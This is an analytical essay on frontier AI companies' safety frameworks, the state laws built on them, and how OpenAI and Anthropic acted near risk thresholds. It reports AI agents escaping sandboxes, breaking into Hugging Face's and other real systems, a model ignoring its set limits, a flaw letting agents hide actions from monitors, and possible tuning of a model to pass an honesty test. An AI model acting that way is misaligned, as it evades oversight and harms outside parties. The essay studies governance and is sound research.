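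*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines OpenAI's framework using the idea of an affordance, which is what an object makes possible or likely for a particular person. A fence that someone can climb discourages her from entering a field, while a wall she cannot climb refuses her entry. Similarly, a policy may allow, encourage, request or demand an action, and only a demand is impossible to work around.

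By this standard, OpenAI's framework requests some safety tests but demands none. The company's chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the Safety Advisory Group, decides how much money and staff the tests receive, and can approve or reject the group's recommendations or decide without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions. Coggins and colleagues also found that the framework prioritizes testing for only 3 of the 24 kinds of risk in a catalogue compiled at MIT.

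The coverage figure is a weaker criticism than it seems, because the catalogue includes problems such as discrimination and environmental harm, which a framework about catastrophes was never meant to cover. The finding that the framework requires nothing depends on a very strict definition. Coggins and colleagues describe the framework as "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but by that standard hardly any company policy would require anything, since a determined chief executive can always get around it. Their point about authority is more useful. If the chief executive overrules the advisory group and releases a model, he has followed the framework's procedure, so a finding of full compliance would not mean that anyone had stopped a dangerous launch.

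### Permission to follow a rival down

Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen frameworks explicitly or implicitly compared a model's risk with that of rival models. The six were those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

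OpenAI's version is among the most detailed. If another developer releases a model with a High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are stronger. Meta includes its version in the definition of its critical threshold, which a model reaches only if a disaster would not happen without that particular model.

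The reasoning is that a terrorist who can already get help from one model gains little from a second, so strict safeguards on the second would cost its developer money without making the world much safer. Williams and colleagues consider this intuitively reasonable, but point out that it holds only if the terrorist knows about the first model and can easily switch to it, and if the two models are not more useful together than apart. For harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, a second unsafe model clearly adds to the total. A second model that might escape control also adds to the risk. If each of two models has an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is almost 2 per cent.

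A company also has to know what its rival's model can do and which safeguards it has. Developers struggle to establish this even for their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Competitors also keep some of their safeguards secret. A company under commercial pressure may be too ready to believe that a rival has been careless.

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which such clauses could lower standards across the industry. In a race to the bottom, one company drops its safeguards and the others quickly follow. In a slower "boiling frog" dynamic, each company makes small reductions that seem harmless individually. Suppose five companies each accept any change that raises total risk by no more than 10 per cent, and each makes two changes of exactly that size. Total risk is then 1.1¹⁰ times its original level, or about 2.6 times. No company has broken its rule, because each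 measured its changes against the current level of risk, which its rivals' changes had helped to raise. Measuring against a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in 2021, would reveal the accumulated increase.

OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than those of a developer with weaker ones should slow a race to lower safeguards, but it does not stop the race if that developer keeps lowering its own. Google DeepMind removed a similar passage in September 2025, although it still allows weaker security for models that resemble publicly available ones with less protection.

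These clauses make a self-fulfilling effect harder to test for, because a company that relaxes its safeguards under one of them is still following its framework and does not need to revise it. The clauses could also make a false belief come true, since a company that wrongly thinks its rivals have lowered their standards may lower its own and give them a reason to follow.

### From company policy to statute

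Governments took up the idea of safety frameworks soon after companies did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published one by 17 May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish their own frameworks. Seven of the twelve frameworks in Zhu's collection first appeared in February 2025, the month of the next summit, in Paris. The timing suggests that many companies adopted a framework to meet a political deadline, and not only out of caution, which makes selection a weaker explanation for these later adopters.

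The European Union then drew up its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories have had to follow it since August 2025, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcement a year later (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026). California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. Illinois has also enacted Senate Bill 315 (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

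| Provision | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write and publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used any | Same as California | Required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Same as California |
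| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The first provision copies what leading companies were already doing, as do the duties to assess and reduce risks, which all four texts contain. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, finds that the strictest American bills failed while those that "mirror industrial practice" passed. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and none of the later state bills in the comparison includes that requirement.

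Legislators in New York and California also dropped compulsory outside evaluation from their bills. In New York, they did so after fierce opposition. In California, Senator Scott Wiener expanded his bill, SB 53, in July 2025. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents the expansion as following the advice of an expert group convened by the governor. Legislators added compulsory evaluation that month and removed it before the bill passed. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

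This history supports Hermle and Leicht's worry that companies will steer regulators towards rules that are easy to satisfy, but Illinois kept the evaluation requirement. People outside the companies also linked the texts. According to CSIS, governments and companies influenced each other, and many of the same academics and campaigners worked in several places. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then helped lead work on the EU Code.

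Because so much of the laws' content comes from company policies, a developer may comply without having changed anything. A law can still preserve a practice that managers would later have dropped, but it can also give them permission to do less. Microsoft cited "regulatory obligations" when it halved the frequency of its framework discussions, and the EU Code requires an assessment only every twelve months. This is one small case, but it resembles Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, in which people who would have done more did only the modest minimum required.

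### The price of a precise promise

SB 53 turns a company's own framework into a legal obligation, with a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. That gives the company a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises that its filter will block 99 per cent of test attacks before any launch, while another promises "appropriate safeguards". Both then release models with filters that block 97 per cent. The first has broken its framework and may be fined, but a regulator would struggle to show that the second has broken its own.

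Several factors work against this. The law lists topics that a framework must cover, and the RAISE Act will require more detail. A $1 million fine is also too small to determine what a large developer writes, though a public finding that it broke the law might do more damage. California also protects employees who report, with reasonable cause, that their employer has violated its published policy. Employees can report a violation more easily when the policy is precise, so the law could make a framework more self-fulfilling by helping staff enforce it. A violation is much harder to identify when the framework promises only "appropriate safeguards", which leaves room for the sort of disagreement that arose over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

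The law also lets developers change their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. A developer that expects to break a commitment can therefore loosen it first. The EU Code calls for a changelog that states how and why the framework changed, and for a copy to be sent to the regulator within five business days.

Zhu argues that neither duty is enough, because a company can justify a revision in general terms without identifying what it changed. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. This would not prevent text adjustment, but a regulator could then judge a launch against the promise the company made before it knew the test results.

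### Separate documents for the regulator

Anthropic found another way to reduce the legal risk of a detailed policy. On 19 December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect, it issued a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In version 3.0 of the voluntary policy, Anthropic says it wants to keep that document focused on its most important measures, and that it addresses the definitions in laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks".

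If the compliance document is the framework that the law enforces, a breach of the voluntary policy alone may carry no fine. Gallagher's finding that the compliance document is much less detailed would then matter more, because the company's most specific promises would be in the policy that the state cannot easily enforce. However, without a separate compliance document, Anthropic might have stripped the voluntary policy of every ambitious goal it could miss. Staff may also take a goal more seriously when their own leaders chose it than when lawyers wrote it for a regulator.

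One security commitment lost most of its detail, but may have gained legal force, when it moved from Anthropic's voluntary policy to its compliance framework. The policy used to say that Anthropic would plan security audits, which it expected to include independent checks of its threat models, sampling of its controls and tests by renowned outside experts. Version 3.0 of the policy omits this, and the compliance framework says that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Zhu found that Anthropic's account of version 3.0 did not connect the two passages.

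Anthropic has revised the compliance framework three times, in March, June and July 2026. Each revision changed the thresholds or risk tiers. In July the company adjusted its threshold for automated research to match a new version of the voluntary policy, so the legally relevant text followed the voluntary one. Anthropic promises a changelog with reasons for each material update, which goes a step beyond what the Californian law requires. But it has removed the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the document, so outsiders cannot check its list of changes against them.

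OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, thirteen months after the current version of its Preparedness Framework. Outsiders who want to check whether either company kept its commitments must decide which document to use. A launch might satisfy the compliance document but violate the voluntary one, and only the violation would give them much evidence about whether the company's description of itself affects its behavior.

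### Before and after January 2026

If the duty to justify changes made companies more open, the strict rate should have fallen after SB 53 took effect. Zhu compared the three revisions completed before January 2026 with the five completed afterwards.

| | Before January 2026 | From January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes not fully announced | 60% (92 of 153) | 67% (160 of 239) |
| Changed commitments that companies weakened, removed or moved | 78% (113 of 144) | 72% (117 of 162) |

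The second row includes xAI's revisions, which the first leaves out because they have no accounts. Companies became slightly less open, and the share of weakenings fell slightly. As Zhu acknowledges, neither change supports a claim about the law's effect. There are very few revisions, and the two groups contain different companies. Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later group, and the Californian law may not apply to Naver, a South Korean company. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56 to 67 per cent, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48.

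The dividing line is also blurred. The EU Code already applied to its signatories when Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025, and companies knew that the Californian law was coming. Anthropic made its large revision of February 2026 for a separate reason: it had decided to stop promising that it would pause regardless of what its rivals did. And if companies responded to the threat of fines by writing separate compliance documents, comparing their main frameworks would miss the most important change.

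### Enforcement so far

As of mid-November 2026, California does not appear to have taken public action against any developer for breaking its own framework. New York cannot do so until its law takes effect. The lack of fines in the first year is only weak evidence that developers complied, because violations may have gone unnoticed and investigations may not yet be public.

SB 53 faced its first serious test in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The law did not cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Wiener called this a mistake. Most of the incidents that developers must report under the law involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the Hugging Face attack involved none of these.

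Other governments may copy what California does next. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November the state published recommendations for further legislation, which include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. If legislators write the standards, a developer will no longer be able to meet them by editing its own safety framework.

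## What developers did when models neared their thresholds

Between July 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly had to decide whether a model had reached a level that their frameworks treat as dangerous. For most of these decisions, they published enough for outsiders to compare the clause that applied with what the company did. It is harder to tell whether the clause caused the decision, because security incidents, government orders and rival launches often came within weeks of the decision.

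### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out long tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice make a known weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for stronger security around models rated High in this category, and for safeguards against misuse before release. OpenAI added automated monitors that could block dangerous answers.

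OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company outlined its preparations in June 2025, as its models approached the threshold. This fits a clause requiring staff to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross the threshold, before anyone has formally decided that it has. But Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May for much the same reason, and OpenAI would have looked careless launching a comparable system without any.

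The rating probably had few downsides for OpenAI beyond the computing power used by the monitors and some refusals to biologists with harmless questions. The company has applied the same safeguards to later models, so the change has lasted, though monitors are fairly cheap to keep once a company has built them.

xAI offers a less clear case. Gallagher reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent on the honesty test in xAI's framework, just under the 50 per cent limit. xAI may have made the model more honest until it complied, as the rule intends, or it may have tuned the model to that particular test. A single score can't distinguish between the two.

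### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, below that level but expected later models to reach it soon.

OpenAI used three sets of hacking tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. For example, it completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), passing all three is necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so OpenAI could have argued for a lower one. It chose High because it could not rule that level out.

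The rating brought new safeguards, which OpenAI says took months of work. Monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent risky requests to an older model, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. The safeguards also burdened security professionals. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 37 per cent of the user prompts that the monitor flagged were actually risky. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits for defensive work.

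However, OpenAI launched the model on the day it announced the rating. Hired testers had found six techniques that reliably got past one of the monitors, and the UK AI Security Institute had developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that the other layers of defence would still make misuse difficult, so it did not delay the launch. The framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and does not set a numerical limit.

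The early preparation matches the framework's instructions, but a company that only feared a hacking scandal would also have prepared. The company may also have wanted publicity, since warning that a coding model is unusually good at hacking advertises the model's skill.

### Did OpenAI break its own rule?

Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework and therefore California's new law. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity. These safeguards protect the company from a model that acts against it while employees are using it. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have them in place.

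OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company called its wording ambiguous and said its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy.

The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the column of the framework that explains the risk, but the column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. Under another part of the framework, OpenAI can cite a model's lack of autonomy when it argues that its safeguards are adequate. On that reading, OpenAI could have relied on the lack of autonomy, but it would have had to make the case in a formal report.

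That would have been difficult. OpenAI conceded that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and used substitutes. OpenAI wrote in the system card that the results suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model make progress over tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for such a report, because it checked the model's actions only afterwards.

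The Midas Project's reading is therefore more natural. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said that if OpenAI disliked the requirement, it could have changed the framework before the launch. Instead, OpenAI published its interpretation alongside the model and promised to make future versions clearer. This is close to text adjustment, since the company interpreted the rule to fit what it had already done. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

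Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. Safeguards against misalignment are meant for this kind of danger. However, the attack involved a different model, and a test may not count as large-scale deployment, so a stricter reading in February might not have prevented it.

Google faced a similar dispute in the same month. In its framework, it promises to run new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. An updated version of its Deep Think system scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that Google had carried out additional ones. A company that can decide a model isn't new may never have to check whether the model has crossed a threshold.

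### Mythos 5 and the higher weapons threshold

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

Both statements can be true, because a well-funded laboratory might work much faster with the model and still be unable to create a new kind of weapon. But no test shows exactly how much help a laboratory would need to create one, so the verdict on CB-2 rests on expert judgement. Outsiders cannot tell from that verdict how much doubt remained, and doubt alone had been enough to trigger the ASL-3 safeguards.

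The pressure Karnofsky described to find that models were below the higher thresholds should have eased once Anthropic dropped the automatic pause. But a finding that Mythos 5 had crossed a threshold would still have been awkward to explain to customers and governments. Anthropic's judgement that it had not could reflect either an honest reading of the evidence or a convenient one, and it had no visible downside for the company.

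The American government soon imposed a much heavier burden. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, which had safeguards, within days of its public release. The order cited national security, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. From then on, any developer whose model was good at hacking had a reason to restrict it, whatever the developer's own framework required.

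### An outside panel grades the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the index in July. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public documents and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven experts then graded each company in each area from A to F, using weights they chose themselves, and the institute averaged their grades.

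Readers can use the grades to compare what companies wrote with what they did. The "safety frameworks" grade covers how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, and the "risk assessment" grade covers testing it has carried out.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
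| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The index urges Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a full safety framework. The same four companies received the only Fs for risk assessment. If frameworks and testing were unrelated, the two groups would match by chance about once in 126 times. But the same experts graded both areas, and a good impression of a company's documents may have raised their opinion of its tests. Selection could also explain the pattern, if companies already inclined to test for risks are more likely to publish frameworks.

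A developer can also run tests without acting on the results. xAI has a framework and runs some tests, but the reviewers found no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that crosses a threshold. They recommended that OpenAI's leaders lose the power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and that the company assess the risks of internal use before employees widely adopt a model. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers could not tell which internal body could halt a launch without the executives' agreement.

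The reviewers also complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally. Within three months of the institute's 3 June cutoff for evidence, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their work without waiting for an agreement among developers.

### The pauses after Hugging Face

OpenAI first responded to the July attack by stopping its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research.

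Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August that it had stopped external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The companies' frameworks do not seem to have required either pause. Under OpenAI's framework, if safeguards seem not to work as expected, the company will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, but it does not have to halt training. Anthropic had removed its automatic pause six months earlier. The incidents are the obvious reason both companies paused. Years of work on safety policies may have made managers more willing to stop, but a company with no framework might also have stopped after its software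 attacked strangers.

### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI was still dealing with the attack when it tested Astra, a then-unreleased model that had played no part in it. On 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

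The framework requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release, and it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules and continued work that did.

By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence from expert-led tests, in which Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model it had rated Critical, and that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. The release began on 3 September, with the most advanced hacking functions initially limited to a small group of testers.

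The burdens were greater than for either High rating. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Its new monitoring of research and training used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models themselves (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The safeguards could also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. If the customer's software used Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task would stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

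### Tracing the Astra decision step by step

Process tracing is a method for studying causes when there is only one case and no comparison group. A researcher lists the steps by which a proposed cause would have produced the outcome, checks whether each step is on record, and does the same for rival explanations.

Some steps must have happened for the explanation to hold. For example, if OpenAI had written its threshold after seeing Astra's results, the threshold could not have guided the decision. Finding that the threshold came first leaves the explanation possible but does little to support it. Other evidence is valuable because the rival explanations would not predict it, such as an email in which a manager cancels a launch date and cites the clause. Such emails are rarely found, so the absence of one proves little.

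| Step that a framework effect would need | Is it on record? | Would it be likely without the framework? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI defined the threshold before it had Astra | Yes, in April 2025 | No |
| Staff tested for the ability during development | Yes, shortly before 7 August | Yes, after the July attack |
| The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results | Not in the three statements of August and September | No, since its role comes from the framework |
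| The finding led to tighter controls on Astra | Yes, from 7 August | Perhaps |
| Development halted until a Critical standard existed | Only in part | Perhaps, because of the attack |
| Release waited until the company judged its safeguards sufficient | Yes, by its own account | Perhaps, to avoid another incident or a government order |

The fourth step is the best evidence of the framework's influence. After the July attack, OpenAI required monitoring for training and evaluations that involved tools, for every model at least as capable as Sol. On 7 August it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools, citing the possible Critical rating. The attack alone does not readily explain why OpenAI added a rule on that date for Astra, which had not taken part.

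The strength of this evidence depends on how a company without thresholds would have behaved. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the framework and the attack are equally likely to explain the additional rule. She estimates a 60 per cent chance of seeing such a rule if the framework was at work, and a 20 per cent chance if only the attack mattered. The probability that the framework was at work is then 75 per cent. But if she thinks a company shaken by the attack would probably have singled out the model best at hacking anyway, and raises the second estimate to 50 per cent, the probability is only about 55 per cent.

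The fifth step counts against a strong framework effect. OpenAI can argue that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical on 7 August, and that it had specified suitable safeguards by the time it did. However, the framework also covers models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical, and OpenAI wrote in it that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, and it did not announce a finished revision when it declared Astra Critical two weeks later.

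The old text never specified safeguards for a Critical model, so it can't be the reason OpenAI chose the ones it did. Some clearly came from the attack. For example, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and the company built a new test of Astra from the hardest tasks in that evaluation.

OpenAI's explanations of the two-week pause also differ. On 18 August it gave both the attack and Astra's possible rating as reasons for slowing down, and Axios reports that it denied only reacting to the breach. On 1 September it wrote that it had paused after the incident to harden its training systems. OpenAI gave no dates for the pause in either statement. If the pause began in July, a conclusion reached on 6 August cannot have caused it.

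California's law, for which OpenAI (2026) had written a separate compliance document in May, could also explain the decision. Even if fear of a fine drove the decision, the rule OpenAI followed still came from its framework. The government's orders over Fable 5 and Sol are a stronger alternative explanation, because they gave OpenAI a reason to limit Astra's hacking functions even without a framework. Publicity may explain why the company announced the rating so quickly, but not why it would accept delays to its research.

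The evidence therefore suggests that the framework had a modest effect. It probably led OpenAI to test for a particular ability, announce the result and impose additional controls on one model. The July attack better explains the training pause and much of what the company built. OpenAI commits in the framework to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, so there should be dated records and minutes that could show whether the group asked for the delay or approved one that managers had already chosen.

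### A second pause and a model held back

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration error and reached the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

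No model had just crossed a threshold, so an event clearly set off this pause. But the earlier reforms affected what happened. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through its expanded monitoring, the system raised an alert about half an hour after the agents had escaped, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. Nobody intervened in time in July, but in September staff could investigate while the training run was still going. The monitoring grew out of both the attack and the Astra finding, so the framework may have contributed to the faster response.

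In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it. In November, OpenAI said it had held the model back to meet its safety standards.

This decision is harder to classify than the pauses. OpenAI's thresholds concern a model's capabilities, while GPT-6.1 Astra's reported fault was its behavior. But once a model is Critical, the framework also requires safeguards against the model acting on its own, and OpenAI can cite reliable obedience to instructions as one argument that those safeguards are adequate. That argument is weaker if the model ignores its limits. The framework could therefore have led OpenAI to withhold the model, but the company could also have been reacting to two embarrassing incidents in three months.

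OpenAI still gave up more by shelving the model than in any of its other release decisions, because it dropped a planned product instead of adding a monitor and launching on time. If internal papers showed that the Safety Advisory Group had rejected the model's safeguards, that would be strong evidence that the framework influenced the decision. The framework may have had little to do with it if executives cancelled the launch because they feared more bad press.

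### On what terms did training resume?

Before OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said the agents had escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. It repaired the weaknesses and found no easy route that an agent could use while evading the monitors.

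OpenAI now trains models in offline environments instead of giving them access to the live internet, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, without each research team having to build its own control.

These changes are substantial, but OpenAI has not cited a framework clause that set the conditions for restarting. Three days earlier, it had called for structured safety documentation before training runs continue, but it has not said whether the restart depended on a completed safety case. Under an if-then commitment, OpenAI would have stated in advance which test results would keep training stopped. Instead, it chose the tests during the pause and judged the results itself.

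Outside checks were limited. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

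When OpenAI proposed its shared limits on 30 November, it cited its September pause as an example of putting safety first despite the competitive disadvantage, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). The pause may have begun as an emergency measure, but OpenAI now has a public reason to repeat it, since rivals and regulators can cite that example the next time a model escapes.

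## Tests that would separate reshaping from its rivals

OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra at a time when its safety framework, the attack on Hugging Face and recent government orders all gave it reasons to do so. Reconstructing that decision step by step cannot fully separate the influence of each, because all three favored tighter controls. Researchers also need observations that they would expect only if the framework had changed the company.

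### An observation for each rival

| Rival explanation | Expected if the framework reshaped the company | Expected under the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Care increases mainly for the risks the framework names | Care increases for dangerous abilities of every kind |
| Codification | The practice starts after staff begin drafting the clause | The practice is older than the clause |
| Text adjustment | A launch complies with the version in force before the test results | The launch complies only with a later version |
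| Symbolic adoption | Bad test results delay launches or lead to new safeguards | Launches go ahead in the same way whatever the results |
| Common outside cause | The company changes when a model crosses its own threshold | Companies change together after an incident, whatever their frameworks require |

A careful company is likely to name the worst dangers in its framework and would have worked hardest on those anyway, so extra care about them does not rule out selection. A better test compares companies on a danger that only one of their frameworks covers. In December 2025, METR listed harmful manipulation among the risks in Google DeepMind's framework but not in OpenAI's, while both frameworks covered biological weapons and hacking. Suppose the two companies' work on hacking had grown at the same rate, but Google DeepMind's work on manipulation had grown faster than OpenAI's. General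 caution could not easily explain that difference, though Google DeepMind might have worried more about manipulation in particular.

The relevant date in a test for codification is when the first draft was written. Staff who are writing a clause about testing may start running the test months before the company publishes anything, and a researcher who used the publication date would mistake this new practice for one that predated the framework.

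A company can take its framework seriously and still never delay a launch, because it may have built the safeguards in advance, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.3-Codex. A researcher checking for symbolic adoption should therefore look at spending on safeguards as well as launch dates.

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic after the security incidents of summer 2026 are what one would expect if both companies were responding to the same outside cause. A framework's effect would be easier to see if a model crossed a threshold when there had been no recent attack, government order or rival launch.

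If testing time rises from 5 days to 15 but managers still choose the launch date before they read the results, the framework has reshaped the company without a self-fulfilling effect.

### What to count

| Outcome | What to record | How the figure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard staff and computing budgets | Posts and computing hours for each risk | The company renames existing posts |
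| Time allowed for testing | Days between testers receiving a near-final model and the release decision | Managers have already decided |
| Releases delayed | Planned date, actual date and the reason given at the time | Managers choose a later planned date to begin with |
| Exemptions granted | Requests approved and refused | Staff stop making requests they expect to fail |
| Internal disagreements overruled | Written objections and what leaders did about them | Staff stop writing objections down |

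Most of these figures need a denominator. A company that doubles its safeguard staff while tripling its workforce has reduced the share of its people who work on safeguards. Thirty exemptions are a lot if staff made 40 requests but few if they made 400.

Leaders who never overrule an objection may be listening to their safety staff, or the staff may have given up objecting. A researcher could tell these apart by checking whether objections fell while tests continued to find problems.

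### A triple difference

Suppose one company adopts a framework and another does not. The table shows invented numbers of safeguard staff at each. "Covered" risks are those in the adopter's framework, and both companies have staff working on them.

| Staff | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter, covered risks | 10 | 40 | +30 |
| Adopter, uncovered risks | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| Non-adopter, covered risks | 8 | 20 | +12 |
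| Non-adopter, uncovered risks | 8 | 16 | +8 |

estimated effect = (30 − 10) − (12 − 8) = 16

The adopter added 20 more people for covered risks than for uncovered ones. The non-adopter added 4 more, perhaps because the whole industry had become more worried about the covered risks. The framework may therefore account for the other 16 people at the adopter. On this estimate, the adopter would have had 24 people working on covered risks without a framework. If staff numbers tend to grow by percentages rather than by fixed amounts, the estimate is 25, so the choice of scale makes little difference here.

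The calculation assumes that, without the framework, the gap between covered and uncovered risks would have widened by the same number of people at both companies. *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna, 2025) explains that the two companies may grow at different rates, and so may the two kinds of work, as long as the difference between the kinds would have changed equally. The assumption fails if the adopter's leaders had already decided to hire ten more biologists and then chose biological weapons as a covered risk. Those ten hires would reflect selection, and the framework's effect would be only six. Figures from earlier years would show whether the adopter's gap was already widening faster, but not whether a new cause, such as an attack by its own agents, had affected one company alone.

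The "before" figure must be measured before anyone acts on the framework. If the adopter hired six of its original ten covered-risk staff to prepare for the framework, those six count toward the framework's effect, which rises to 22.

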